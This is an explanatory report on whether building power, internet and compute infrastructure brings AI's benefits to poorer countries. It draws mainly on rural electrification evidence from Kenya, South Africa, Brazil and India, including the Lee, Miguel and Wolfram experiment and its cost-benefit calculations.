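# Infrastructure-first strategies and the uneven global spread of AI's benefits

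## Infrastructure-first strategies and the steps from a connection to a benefit

An infrastructure-first strategy builds physical capacity, such as power grids, internet links and data centres, before or instead of providing the other things people need to use it. Governments, development banks and technology companies now pursue such strategies so that poorer countries can gain from artificial intelligence (AI). Two Microsoft executives, Smith and Crampton, wrote in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (February 2026) that AI use in the Global North (roughly, the richer economies) was about twice that in the Global South, and that the gap was widening. One likely reason is that an AI service needs electricity, a network signal and, somewhere in the world, a data centre with specialised chips, and many low-income countries are short of all three.

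Development agencies made a similar bet on rural electrification. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. AI appears to be another. Han Sheng Chia compared the two in an April 2024 blog post for the Center for Global Development, *Cutting Through the Noise*, and warned that a connection alone may do little for a poor household. Much depends on complementary inputs, which are things that make a technology more valuable. For electricity these include appliances, credit and a road to market. For AI they might be literacy, a model that handles the local language well, or a clinic that has medicine in stock when a chatbot advises a mother to go there.

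### Programmes for power, internet and computing power

Few programmes are purely infrastructure-first. Most also put some money into skills or prices, and the label depends on where most of the money goes and what comes first.

The main programme for power is Mission 300, which the World Bank Group and the African Development Bank launched in 2024 to connect 300 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa to electricity by 2030. The World Bank is responsible for 250 million. In June 2026 the two banks announced that they had connected more than 50 million people in 40 countries. By then they had committed nearly $15 billion and attracted about $4.5 billion in co-financing, according to the World Bank's *Under Mission 300, A New Way of Doing Business* (2026). Africa Confidential's *Electricity drive confronts financing gap* (2026) reported that development finance pledges had passed $50 billion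 by July, but doubted that pledges would fix weak payment systems, currency risk or tariffs that politicians hold down. It also argued that the programme favoured "bankable governments" over the countries where people most lack power.

The count of 50 million people starts in July 2023 and includes projects that the banks approved before Mission 300 existed. The banks' reason, according to Xinhua's *Over 50 mln Africans connected to electricity under continental power access program* (2026), is that large energy projects take years to deliver anything. The World Bank's *Mission 300 Progress Portal* covers only new connections, and for some projects the bank estimates the number of people by multiplying connections by household size. The result measures how many people live with a connection, not how much power they use. Reaching 50 million people in about three years works out to some 17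 million a year, and reaching the remaining 250 million by the end of 2030 would take about 55 million a year. The World Bank reports that the pace has nearly doubled since the start.

The World Bank approved the Inclusive Digitalization in Eastern and Southern Africa programme (IDEA) in June 2024 to expand internet access. According to the World Bank's *Digitalizing Eastern and Southern Africa*, the programme has a budget of up to $2.48 billion and covers 15 countries, starting with Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Malawi. It aims to benefit over 180 million people by 2032. At the launch, high-speed internet covered 64 percent of the region's population (World Bank, 2024). A second phase followed, including a $100 million grant to Zambia announced in September 2025 (World Bank, 2025). IDEA is only partly an infrastructure-first programme, since it also works on skills and on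 the price of data and devices. The World Bank's *Inclusive Digitalization in Eastern and Southern Africa Program* (2024) lists low usage as a problem alongside limited coverage.

Compute, the specialised chips that train and run AI models together with the power and buildings around them, is mostly a private venture so far. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, recently opened a site in Cape Town with 2,000 graphics processing units (GPUs). *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) cites unnamed people, quoted by Bloomberg, who said that the company wants up to $1 billion more, mainly for Nvidia chips, and that the Cape Town site was already full. *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026) reports a talk by Boyd Chislett, a Cassava executive, who said that Africa has a fifth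 of the world's people and under 1 percent of its data centre facilities. He estimated that 40,000 GPUs, a small number by American standards, would need over 100 megawatts. At that rate the Cape Town site would draw about 5 megawatts, so any programme to expand compute must also provide the power to run it.

The nearest public counterpart is the AI 10 Billion Initiative of the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). In October, UNDP (2026) described a plan to mobilise $1 billion a year for a decade for energy, data and skills as well as chips, beginning in five countries and reaching twenty by the end of 2027. The sponsors' job forecasts are best read as aspirations. The February launch announcement, carried by eTrade for all, forecast up to 40 million new jobs by 2035, and by October the figure was 25 million. Microsoft's own plan is larger than any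 of these, at $50 billion across the Global South by the end of the decade. In its last fiscal year, the company put more than $8 billion into data centres serving those countries and more than $2 billion into technology access and skills programmes there.

### The case for building first

Part of the case for putting infrastructure first is that AI depends on it. Smith and Crampton call infrastructure "a prerequisite for AI diffusion", and failures are easy to find where it is missing. Raj Kumar, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes an attempt in Zambia to run CAD4TB, a program that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, on distant servers. The clinics lacked the bandwidth, so the implementers switched to a version that works offline. This was faster than building a network, but it would not have solved a lack of electricity.

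The economic part of the argument concerns fixed costs. A power line costs nearly the same whether the household at the end of it runs one bulb or a workshop, and a mobile mast costs the same whether ten people use it or a thousand. Chia put the price of universal broadband in Africa at $100 billion. A private firm will build only where it expects enough paying customers to cover such costs. It also has no reason to count benefits that its customers do not pay for, such as a refrigerator that keeps vaccines cold for the whole district. Private firms therefore build less than would be worthwhile for the country, which leaves a role for public money. Partly for this reason, Mission 300's sponsors use grants, guarantees and cheap loans to draw private providers into places that were too costly to serve. In Nigeria, such schemes have connected more than 4.5 million people.

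Kumar also argues that development banks should "fund the rails" and leave the applications to others, because aid budgets are shrinking and local entrepreneurs have a better record than foreign agencies at designing services people want. His main evidence is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service on which a large part of East Africa's commerce now runs. But the same history is also evidence against building first. Kumar recalls that development experts were still paying for landlines while millions of Africans were buying mobile phones. Because infrastructure lasts for decades, choosing the wrong kind has long-lasting effects. His list of basics also goes well beyond cables, to digital identity, payment networks and research on African and South Asian languages.

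### From a connection to a benefit

Several things have to happen between a new power line and a better-off household. Someone builds the line. The household connects. Its members take up the service and then use it enough to matter. They have the complementary inputs that make the use worth something, and the use turns into income, health or learning. A rough way to write this down is as a product:

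Net benefit = (people reached × take-up × use per person × value per use) − cost

*People reached* are those who could have the service if they wanted it. *Take-up* is the share of them who accept it. *Use per person*, or intensity of use, is how much each person who accepts the service uses it. *Value per use* is what a typical use is worth to the user. Complementary inputs mainly raise value per use, but they also raise use per person, since a family without a refrigerator has little reason to buy more power. *Cost* covers building and running the system, whoever pays.

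Official targets tend to measure the earliest steps. The share of a population with a signal measures how many people a network reaches. Mission 300's headline figure combines reach with take-up, because a household with a new connection has already accepted it. A count of GPUs measures a step before both reach and take-up.

Value is the hardest term to measure. Economists often use consumer surplus, which is the most users would pay for a service minus what they do pay. A family that would pay $9 a month for electric light but pays $5 has a surplus of $4. A very poor family cannot offer much money, so a low surplus may reflect its poverty as much as the uselessness of the service. Researchers therefore also measure earnings, health and test scores, where possible with a randomised trial. They randomly choose which households or villages get a connection, or a discount on one, and later compare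 them with the rest. Because the groups were chosen by chance, researchers can attribute later differences to the connection. Simply comparing villages with and without power would mostly measure existing differences in wealth, because grids tend to reach richer places first.

Suppose a government pays for mobile masts that bring a signal to 1 million people, and 30 percent of them sign up for an AI service that answers farming questions. Each user asks two questions a year, and each answer is worth 50 cents. The yearly benefit is 1,000,000 × 0.30 × 2 × $0.50, or $300,000. If the masts cost $5 million a year to pay off and run, the programme loses $4.7 million a year. If the government doubles the number of masts and reaches 2 million people, the yearly benefit rises by $300,000 and the cost by $5 million, so the loss grows to $9.4 million.

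Suppose it had instead left the masts alone and got people to use the service every week. The benefit would be $7.8 million, which leaves $2.8 million a year to spend on increasing use, perhaps through cheaper data or a voice version in the local language. This may overstate the benefit, because a farmer's fifty-second question of the year is probably worth less than the first. At an average of 25 cents per question, the benefit would be $3.9 million, still less than the masts cost.

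The total is a product, so doubling reach doubles it, as doubling any other term would. Here that adds little because the benefit was very small to begin with, and the cost doubles too. Reach also cannot exceed the size of the population, whereas use started so low that it had room to rise 26-fold. The example leaves out calls, payments and the other uses of a signal, which would considerably strengthen the case for masts.

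Reach also affects take-up, use and the value of each use. As a network expands, the people it newly reaches are usually poorer and more remote than those it already covers, so take-up and use may fall. Payment services such as M-PESA, however, become more useful to each customer as more people join, so wider reach raises the value of each use.

### The comparison with rural electrification

Chia starts from a randomised evaluation in rural Kenya, in which households newly connected to electricity were no better off after 16 or 32 months and their children had learned no more. Many could afford a light bulb but not the equipment to expand a business. Chia had been confident of the opposite result. The Center for Global Development post concludes that the benefits of general-purpose technologies, and of the costly networks that carry them, still depend on what households and firms can afford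 and choose to do.

Chia cautioned that the Kenyan result is no argument against subsidising connections, that it may not hold in other places, and that benefits may still appear with time. The post also contains no measurements of AI's effects on anyone. Chia argued by analogy and then proposed using the phone networks that poor people already pay for, without waiting for the $100 billion. Among households without the programme in the Kenyan study, 5 percent had electricity and 85 percent had a mobile phone. During the Covid-19 school closures in Botswana, teachers gave about three hours of instruction over eight weeks by text message and short weekly calls, and a randomised trial found large learning gains. An AI model might make such calls at far greater scale, but Chia wanted trials of that too, since children may have worked for a teacher in a way they would not for a machine.

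Smith and Crampton write that a century of unequal access to electricity widened the gap between North and South, and conclude that building infrastructure is urgent. This is compatible with the Kenyan finding. A country without a grid may fall behind even if one more village household gains little from joining it, because a trial among households cannot measure what a nation gains from electric factories. Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority* recounts a related argument from a panel chaired by the World Bank economist Gaurav Nayyar. The panellists said that people first saw electricity as a better gas lamp and missed the electrification of factories, and they thought the same mistake was under way with AI. They were mostly arguing against the economist Mohamed El-Erian, who had stressed the urgency of putting the "fundamental wiring" in place.

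The comparison could fail in at least two ways, both of which mainly concern cost and reach. Neither would show how much people use AI or what they get from it.

Countries can rent AI from abroad. Electricity has to come by wire or from a panel or generator nearby, but a data centre on another continent can answer a request to an AI model in seconds. A country can therefore have AI services without paying for a data centre, and its users share the fixed cost with customers elsewhere. Kenya's experience is therefore less of a warning about AI services, which need no new national network of their own. The option to rent also weakens the case for building compute at home, unless a government wants the control over data and supply that Chislett calls "AI sovereignty".

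AI also reaches people through phones they already own. A Kenyan family with a new power line still had to buy an appliance, whereas a smartphone is both the connection and the appliance. Almost every smartphone can be used to ask an AI chatbot several free questions a day, according to NextBillion's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI* (2025). The same analysis estimates that around 1.7 billion mobile phones have no active internet service. Roughly a billion people have these phones, including some of the world's poorest and most remote, and the price of a text message may be keeping them from using AI.

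## The Kenyan electrification experiment: demand, cost and effects

The Kenyan result that surprised Chia comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* by Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020), published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. A manuscript with the same title, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), presents the data and calculations in detail. Few earlier studies of electrification had compared benefits directly with costs. The three economists measured what households would pay for a connection, what it cost to build one, and how households were living nearly three years later, all in the same villages.

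### How the experiment worked

Kenya had already built much of the expensive part of its rural grid. By June 2014 its Rural Electrification Authority had brought power to 89 percent of the 23,167 schools, clinics and market centres on its list, at a cost of more than $100 million a year. Its lines therefore ran close to many homes, but few of those homes had power. In 150 communities in Busia and Siaya, two counties in western Kenya, researchers counted every household within 600 metres of a transformer and found 94.5 percent unconnected. Nearly all of the unconnected households gave the price as a reason. A connection cost $398, and most rural Kenyans had an income of less than $1,000 a year. Kenya Power, the national utility, put its own cost at $1,435 per connection and had unsuccessfully asked the government to let it charge $796.

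The researchers drew 2,289 households at random from the 12,001 that were unconnected, about 15 in each community. To limit building costs, the Authority had asked them to leave out homes more than 400 metres from a low-voltage line, which ruled out about 15 percent. The researchers then randomly assigned each community one connection price for all its sampled households. The price was the usual $398 in 75 communities, $284 in 25, $171 in 25 and zero in the remaining 25.

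Randomizing prices by community also let the researchers estimate how cost falls with scale. A line that serves ten neighbours costs less per household than a line that serves one, and more neighbours connect when the price is lower. The random prices therefore created random variation in the size of each construction project.

Between May and August 2014, the households with a discount received a letter from the Authority giving them eight weeks to accept and pay. The offer included a free prepaid meter and free basic wiring worth about $34, which consisted of a board with one bulb socket, two power outlets and two small circuit breakers. The first household got power in September 2014 and the last in December 2015. Surveyors returned in 2016 and late 2017, about 16 and 32 months after connection, and reached 97 and 94 percent of the original sample. In 2016 they also gave short language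 and mathematics tests to 2,302 children aged 12 to 15. The researchers had registered in advance which outcomes they would examine, which limited their ability to select striking results afterwards.

### What households would pay

At the full price of $398, 1.3 percent of households connected. Take-up was about 6 percentage points higher at $284, about 23 points higher at $171, and about 95 points higher when the connection was free.

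Kenya's energy ministry and the researchers had both forecast far higher demand at the two middle prices than the experiment found. The government used the ministry's forecast to justify the $171 price in its national scheme, the Last Mile Connectivity Project, which it announced in May 2015 with money mainly from the African Development Bank and the World Bank. Lee and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair to the ministry, because it was predicting take-up across rural Kenya and did not say how long households would have to find the money.

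Better-off households were more likely to buy at the middle prices. At $171, for instance, the discount raised take-up by about 20 percentage points more where the respondent had attended secondary school. *The Economic and Social Impacts of Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2020), a plan for a later survey, also mentions some evidence that households willing to pay more gained more. But among households that had paid one of the reduced prices, 29 percent said they had gone without basic goods to do so, and 19 percent said they had not paid school fees.

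### What a connection cost

The project spent $585,999 on 101.6 kilometres of line to connect 478 households, an average of $1,226 each. Because most of these projects were small, that average overstates what it would cost to connect everybody at once. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the costs of projects of different sizes:

Average cost per connection = 2,453 ÷ M + 999 − 3.2 × M

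M is the number of households in a community that connect together. The first term is the fixed cost of bringing a line into the community, which the households share. The other two terms allow each further connection to cost slightly less than the last, since the line is already nearer. Connecting one household alone would cost about $3,450, and connecting ten would cost about $1,210 each. For a whole community, about 85 unconnected households on average, the estimate is $739 each (the rounded coefficients above give slightly more).

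The marginal cost of connecting a household is about $999 − 6.5 × M, where M is the number of households connected. In a community of 85 households, the last and cheapest connection therefore costs roughly $450. Only 1.3 percent of households would pay even $398, so the demand curve lies below the marginal cost curve throughout, and the next connection always costs more than it is worth to the household receiving it.

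The $739 figure is partly an engineering estimate. No community in the experiment came near full coverage, because the researchers made offers to only about 15 households in each. For the high end of the curve, they used budgets that the Authority's staff drew up for 15 communities at 60, 80 and 100 percent coverage. The coefficient of −3.2 also has a standard error of 3.6, so it is unclear how quickly costs fall.

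*Donor Contracting Conditions and Public Procurement* (Wolfram, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) compared villages in the later national scheme where the African Development Bank paid for the work with nearby villages where the World Bank did. The average connection cost $563 in the African Development Bank villages and $728 in the World Bank villages. The World Bank's contracts and inspections delayed completion by 16 months but led to better construction. The experiment's figure of $739 was higher than both averages, but it did not overstate the cost of a mass programme by much, and hardly at all compared with the World Bank sites.

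### Setting surplus against cost

If the government connected every household in an average community for free, the work would cost $62,618, according to the curve above. Lee and colleagues estimated the value of the connections by adding up the most each household would have paid, based on how many accepted at each price. The total was $12,421, or $147 per household, all of which counts as consumer surplus because the connection is free. This leaves a shortfall of $50,197, or about $593 per household.

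Part of this calculation is a guess. The researchers never asked for more than $398, so they could not observe how much the keenest 1.3 percent would have paid, and they estimated it by extending the demand curve in a straight line. When they instead assumed that this group would pay as much as $3,000, the loss was still $39,422 per community.

Charging $171 would not help much. Based on the experiment, an estimated 23.7 percent of households would connect, so the fixed cost would be spread over fewer of them. The loss per community would fall to $18,809, but the loss per connected household would rise to $935.

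There is another way to reach the value of a connection. People want one in order to use electricity, so its worth should equal the surplus they get from the power over the years. Lee and colleagues assumed that the demand for power follows a straight line, which implies:

Monthly surplus = (price per kWh × kWh used) ÷ (2 × elasticity)

Elasticity is the percentage by which a household cuts its electricity use when the price rises by 1 percent. A household that hardly cuts back must value its power highly, so a low elasticity means a large surplus. In the second survey, newly connected households used an average of 10.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, about a third of what it takes to run basic lights, a television and a fan every day. At 10 kWh a month, a price of $0.12 per kWh and an elasticity of 0.15, the surplus is $4 a month, or $48 a year. Over a 30-year life, after a 188-day wait for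 the connection and at a discount rate of 15 percent a year, that is worth $293 today.

The researchers had no elasticities for Kenya and used American estimates as their lower bound. In each range in the table, the smaller figure is for an elasticity of 0.45 and the larger is for 0.15.

| Monthly use | Who uses this much | Surplus over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kWh | Households newly connected in the experiment | $98 to $293 |
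| 10 kWh, growing 10 percent a year | A hypothetical case | $219 to $658 |
| 70 kWh | Households already connected before the experiment | $684 to $2,053 |
| 190 kWh | The average household in Nairobi | $1,857 to $5,572 |

Under every assumption, a connection is worth far less than $739 at 10 kWh a month and far more at 190 kWh. The break-even point is between 25 and 76 kWh a month, depending on the elasticity assumed. A Nairobi household gets nineteen times the surplus of a newly connected village household because it uses nineteen times the power.

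The discount rate also has a large effect. At 15 percent a year, a dollar of surplus ten years from now counts for about 25 cents. At 5 percent, the same formula would value a steady 10 kWh a month at $240 to $720, and even the top of that range is just under the cost. If use also grew by 10 percent a year, the range would be roughly $950 to $2,800, and the benefits would exceed the cost at any of the elasticities. But a household would then be using about 160 kWh a month in its thirtieth year, a little below the Nairobi average. The economic case for mass connection probably depends on something like that growth.

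### Effects on the households

To measure the effects of electrification, Lee and colleagues pooled the two surveys and compared households offered a free connection with those that faced the full price. The free offer raised the share of households on the grid by 83 percentage points.

Electricity use changed much less than access did. The free offer added $1.81 to a household's monthly electricity spending and cut its monthly kerosene spending by $0.90. The researchers detected no change in total energy spending. Television ownership rose by 9 percentage points, from 21 percent, and ownership of an electric iron by 3 points, from 5 percent. On average, the offer added about one type of appliance for every three households.

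Earnings, assets, consumption, health and test scores showed no detectable change. The researchers combined the economic outcomes into one index and the non-economic ones into another, each measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely households differ. The offer raised the economic index by 0.02 of a standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.06, and the non-economic index by 0.01, with a standard error of 0.04. The true economic effect probably lies within two standard errors of its estimate, between a loss of 0.10 and a gain of 0.14, so a large improvement in living standards is unlikely.

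The estimates for single outcomes are less certain. Households with the free offer owned $101 more in assets than the others, who had $1,237 on average, but the standard error was $76, so the true difference could be zero or as much as a fifth of that average. Monthly earnings per person were $1 lower, with a standard error of $2 and an average of only $12, so the true effect could still be a gain that would matter a good deal to a poor family. The indices are more precise because they combine several outcomes, though the researchers had not specified them in advance.

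Two outcomes did change. People in the free group worked 2.5 fewer hours a week, against an average of about 50, although electricity had been hoped to bring more work. When a study tests so many outcomes, some will change by chance, and after the researchers corrected for this, the fall in hours was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. Life satisfaction rose by 0.17 of a standard deviation, which remained significant after the correction. Lee and colleagues suggest that electricity may improve lives in some way their other questions missed. They also suggest that grateful respondents may have told surveyors what they thought the surveyors wanted to hear, or that a connection may confer a status that fades once the neighbours have one too.

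By the time of the surveys, 12 percent of households in the comparison group had joined the grid, and 14 percent used a home solar system as their main source of light. Almost no one in the free group relied on solar for lighting. Some families had in effect swapped solar light for grid light, so the experiment measured what the grid adds to the mix of kerosene and solar that people already had.

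### Objections and replies

Perhaps many families wanted electricity but could not raise the money in eight weeks. Before the experiment, the researchers asked households whether they would accept a connection at various hypothetical prices. At $171, 58 percent said yes. When told they would have to pay within six weeks, 27 percent said yes, close to the 24 percent who actually paid. Households with poor-quality walls or no bank account were the most likely to change their answer. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that lack of credit reduces demand.

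Lack of credit may not reduce demand enough to change the conclusion that connections cost more than households value them. Households' answers to the question without a deadline imply a surplus of about $447 per household, three times the experimental figure but well below the $739 cost at full coverage. Their answers to a question offering payment by instalments imply $744, which is less than the experiment's average cost of $1,226 per connection but would let the programme roughly break even at full coverage. The researchers doubt the instalment answers. About half of the households said they would accept a package worth $915 in present value, twice the share that took up a real offer at $171, and the answers hardly varied with the size of the debt.

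The results for households that received free connections are better evidence against this objection, because their incomes and health still did not measurably improve. They don't rule it out, since a family that cannot borrow to pay for a connection cannot borrow to buy a refrigerator or a welding machine either. Credit for appliances, which the experiment did not offer, might have changed the result.

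The short offer could also have made demand look too high, since a temporary discount tempts people to buy sooner than they otherwise would. Households don't seem to have been waiting for a better offer, as none of the 397 that gave a reason for declining a discount mentioned a lower price in future.

Outages may have discouraged people too. During the roughly 14 months when the Authority was connecting households, 29 of the 150 transformers suffered a long blackout, lasting four months on average and in one case a full year. Households also waited an average of 188 days between filing their papers and receiving power. Lee and colleagues estimate that ending the breakdowns would add $33 to each household's surplus and ending the delays would add $46. These figures assume that value rises in proportion to the days of service, which they call a rough approximation. The figure for outages is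 probably too low, because a shopkeeper who expects a four-month blackout may never buy a freezer, and so loses the benefit of one even when the power is on.

Corruption and waste raised the cost. People sent by the researchers to count electricity poles found 21 percent fewer than the plans had called for, although contractors had billed almost exactly the budgeted total. In a sample of detailed invoices, transport charges were 33 percent higher than the routes implied. Removing a fifth of the cost would lower it to $582 at full coverage. That is close to the $563 that Wolfram and colleagues found at the African Development Bank's sites, and a surplus of $147 would cover only about a quarter of either figure. This estimate also leaves out the transformers because the government had already paid for them. At a median price of $21,820, they would add about $260 per household in an average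 community, although part of that would be attributable to the schools and clinics on the same line.

A household's connection may also benefit neighbours who did not pay for it, for example when they come round to watch television or charge a phone. The researchers surveyed 1,328 other households in the same communities and found no convincing sign of such gains, but their estimates were imprecise. They offered connections to only about 15 of some 85 households per community, so the results would also miss any benefit that appears only when most of a village has power, such as a livelier market or a repair shop with enough customers.

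The final simulation combines all the improvements: household incomes grow by 3 percent a year for thirty years, credit is easy to get, the power supply is reliable, households are connected immediately and no poles are stolen. The surplus is then $665 per household and the cost $582, a gain of $83. The method based on electricity use gives a gain of $166 if use grows by 10 percent a year. Easy credit adds $301 to the first estimate, more than anything else. Mass connection can therefore produce a net gain in principle, but on the experimental figures nearly all of these conditions must hold at the same time.

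### The national scheme and later follow-ups

The Last Mile Connectivity Project let evaluators study whole villages. In 2022 the African Development Bank's *Impact Evaluation of the AfDB-supported Kenya Last Mile Connectivity Project, Phase I* compared 5,290 households in six counties, some just inside the scheme's 600-metre limit and some just outside it. Monthly consumption spending was 1,704 shillings (about $17) higher inside the limit. The evaluators found no significant effect on income and none on employment or household business ownership. People used the power mostly for light and entertainment, and the evaluators thought its price kept them from using it for work. Children were more likely to study at night, and average grades rose in the secondary school examination but not in the primary one.

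This agrees with the experiment on income and jobs but not on consumption. The evaluation is weaker evidence in one respect, since it had no survey from before the scheme and relied on the two sides of the boundary being alike. It also found that households inside the limit were sharing power with neighbours outside it. Those neighbours would have benefited too, so the comparison would understate the scheme's effects. The experiment largely avoids this problem because its comparison households lived in different communities.

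The hardest objection to answer is that 32 months is too soon to judge the effects. A child who studies under a better light may not earn any more for fifteen years. Lee and colleagues accept that mass electrification might change a society slowly, through schooling, access to news or children's later work. They looked for early signs of this and found none. Test scores had not risen, and respondents knew no more about politics than before. They suggest that rural Kenyans may be too poor now to use much electricity, and that another decade or two of rising incomes could let them buy the appliances that would make it useful.

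Lee and colleagues began a third survey of the same households in October 2019, about five years after the original offers, and it was due to finish in February 2020. They planned to look especially at the education of people who had been adolescents at the start, and at whether families were using solar panels alongside the grid or in place of it. A plan for a related study of schools, *The Impacts of Electrification on Secondary Education* by Lee, Miguel and colleagues (2021), refers to the analysis of these households but gives no results. The trial's registry entry, *Evaluation of Mass Electricity Connections in Kenya*, marks the study as completed and lists no papers from it, but that may mean little because the entry also omits the 2020 article.

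The best longer-term evidence comes from Rwanda. In *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues followed 41 communities that had joined the grid up to ten years earlier. Nearly half of the households there still had no connection, and even among those directly under the lines, the share with power barely passed 80 percent. Households with power used little of it and owned few appliances, and neither figure had risen over time. If rural Kenya follows the same course, time alone will not raise electricity use enough to make mass connection worth its cost.

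## Why other electrification programmes found larger gains

The Kenyan experiment found little gain from connecting households to the grid, but researchers had earlier reported large gains in South Africa, Brazil and other countries. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, compared the studies to explain why their results differ. Methods explain part of the difference, since some of the largest estimates have not held up when re-examined. But the programmes also reached different places and people, and some provided much more than a grid connection.

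### Methods in South Africa and Brazil

Governments tend to run power lines first to places that are growing or that support the ruling party, and researchers without a randomised trial have to account for this. Many economists therefore look for an instrument, something that changes a place's chance of getting power but affects its economy in no other way.

*The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (Dinkelman, 2010) used the slope of the land to estimate how electrification affected jobs in South Africa. After apartheid ended, the government set out to connect 2.5 million homes in five years. Connections are more expensive on steep ground, so flatter communities were more likely to get power, and slope has no other obvious link to jobs. Dinkelman found that electrification raised women's employment by 9 to 9.5 percentage points within five years, from a base of 7 percent. Men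 and women worked longer hours, women's wages fell and men's earnings rose. Dinkelman's explanation was that electricity freed women from housework and let people start very small businesses.

The estimate is the difference in women's employment between flat and steep communities, divided by the difference in the share that get power. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of flat communities get power but only 10 percent of steep ones, and that 10 percent of women have jobs in the flat communities and 8 percent in the steep ones. The estimated effect of full electrification is then 2 ÷ 0.20, or 10 percentage points. If flat land also makes roads cheaper to build, and the roads account for one of the two points, the true effect is 5 points. The error is larger when slope is a weak instrument, meaning that it has little influence on who gets power. If the gap in power were only 4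 points, the same one point from roads would add 25 points to the estimate.

Bensch, Gotz and Peters (2020), in *Effects of rural electrification on employment*, found that slope was a weak instrument in the South African data. Slope also influenced where roads went, and it predicted employment even in areas without electricity, where it could not have worked through power lines. Dinkelman had run a placebo test and other checks for this kind of error, so the dispute is partly over which test to trust. The dispute is hard to settle because Nelson Mandela's government was investing in many other public works in the same poor communities. Electricity may well have brought more women into work, but the size of the effect is now very uncertain.

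In their study of Brazil, Lipscomb, Mobarak and Barham (2013) used a more elaborate instrument, an imaginary grid. A model scored about 32,500 evenly spaced points on the map by how well their geography suited a hydropower dam, and placed dams at the best sites first. An algorithm then joined each dam to two substations by the cheapest route it could find, and the model treated every point within 50 kilometres as having power. Because the model used only geography, a county's place on the imaginary grid should not have depended on its economic prospects. The economists used the grid to predict which counties actually gained power between 1960 and 2000. They concluded that electrification greatly raised housing values and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy.

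Ankel-Peters, Bensch and Vance (2023) re-ran the analysis in *Spotlight on Researcher Decisions*. They had already found that the study defined the Amazon inconsistently, and Lipscomb and Mobarak had published a correction with a different specification because the instrument was very weak under the old one. Ankel-Peters and colleagues then removed further errors from the data. None of the 14 statistically significant effects in the original study remained significant. The effect on the Human Development Index fell to zero. The effect on housing values was still 16.9 percent of the average, but chance could easily have produced it.

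*Supplemental Appendix for Comment on "Development Effects of Electrification"* works through one of the errors. About 1,000 Brazilian municipalities were created in the 1990s and had no usable figures for 2000. In one county with four municipalities, two had education scores of 0.803 and 0.763, and the other two were new and had none. The population-weighted average of the known scores is 0.787. The original code got 0.534 because it divided by the population of all four, in effect giving the new municipalities a score of zero.

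The imaginary grid could also change each time the algorithm ran, because there were far too many possible networks to compare. Ankel-Peters and colleagues ran it 100 times. With the corrected specification but the old data, the effect on the Human Development Index was positive and significant at the 10 percent level in 98 of the runs. After they repaired the data, it was significant in one. *Comment on "Development Effects of Electrification"* (Ankel-Peters, Bensch and Vance, 2026), accepted by the journal that published the original study, concludes that the Brazilian results are not robust. The original study no longer supports a claim of large gains, although a one-sixth rise in housing values would matter if a better method confirmed it.

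Even with perfect methods, these studies would have measured something different from the Kenyan experiment. South Africa's programme was also meant to connect all schools and clinics. Brazil expanded its transmission lines from 2,359 kilometres in 1950 to 167,443 in 2000 and built power stations to match. A study of whole counties can also include gains to factories and their workers.

### Village size in India

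The best evidence on how location affects the gains from electrification comes from India, which launched a programme in 2005 to start or expand electricity supply in over 400,000 villages in 27 states. The programme ran lines for shops, irrigation pumps and public buildings as well as homes, and it connected poor households for free. Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, measured its effects in two ways.

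Burlig and Preonas used an eligibility rule. In the programme's first wave, a village qualified only if at least one of its neighbourhoods had 300 people. A village of 310 is much like a village of 290, so any sharp difference between villages on either side of the line is probably due to the programme. Villages could not have inflated their numbers to qualify, because the government used the 2001 census, taken four years before it announced the scheme. The study compared over 10,000 villages near the line, all with a single neighbourhood. Eligibility brought commercial power to one in 13 of the villages that had lacked it, and added about half an hour of commercial power a day on average. Three to five years later, spending per person was no higher, and the study could rule out a gain of more than 2 percent.

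The cutoff can't be used to measure effects in larger villages, so Burlig and Preonas also compared districts funded at different times. A first wave of 229 districts received money between 2005 and 2008, and another 331 received it between 2008 and 2011. The comparison was between the change in household spending in the early districts and the change in the rest. The early districts were poorer to begin with, so this method assumes that spending in the two groups would otherwise have changed similarly, after adjusting for state trends and initial spending. That is a stronger assumption than the cutoff method requires. Over this period the programme connected about one in seven of the early districts' unconnected households, and spending per person rose by 3 percent, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

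Burlig and Preonas scaled up their estimates to predict the effect of connecting every household, because the programme connected only one in seven. By these estimates, full electrification did not raise spending in smaller villages (median population 1,043), and the researchers could rule out a gain above 30 percent. In larger villages (median population 2,076), it nearly doubled spending. But the programme had raised the share of households with power there by only 4.3 percentage points, so scaling to 100 multiplied the estimate and its error by about 23. The true effect could be anything from a 40 percent fall to more than a tripling. The pattern among firms makes a real gain more believable. In villages of more than 3,000 people, the programme increased the number of firms by 10 percent and their employees by 9 percent, but there was no such growth in smaller villages.

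Burlig and Preonas then compared benefits with costs. The official allowance was 1.8 million rupees (about $39,000) per village plus 2,200 rupees (about $47) per household. They valued the power with the same surplus formula as the Kenyan study, using a price of 2.64 rupees per kWh and an elasticity of 0.62. A newly connected household in a smaller village used about 54 kWh a month, for a surplus of 2.64 × 54 ÷ (2 × 0.62), or about 115 rupees a month. In larger villages, such a household used 73 kWh, worth about 156 rupees. The internal rate of return is the yearly return at which the discounted benefits, here over 20 years, equal the cost.

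| Village population | Fixed cost per household, at five people each | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30,000 rupees | 0% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 rupees | 13% |
| 2,000 | 4,500 rupees | 33% |

Development banks often look for a return of 10 to 12 percent. A return of 0 percent means that 20 years of benefits just add up to the original cost. As village size rises from 300 to 1,000 people, nearly all the improvement in returns comes from sharing the fixed cost among more homes. Above 1,000 people, households in larger villages also use more power.

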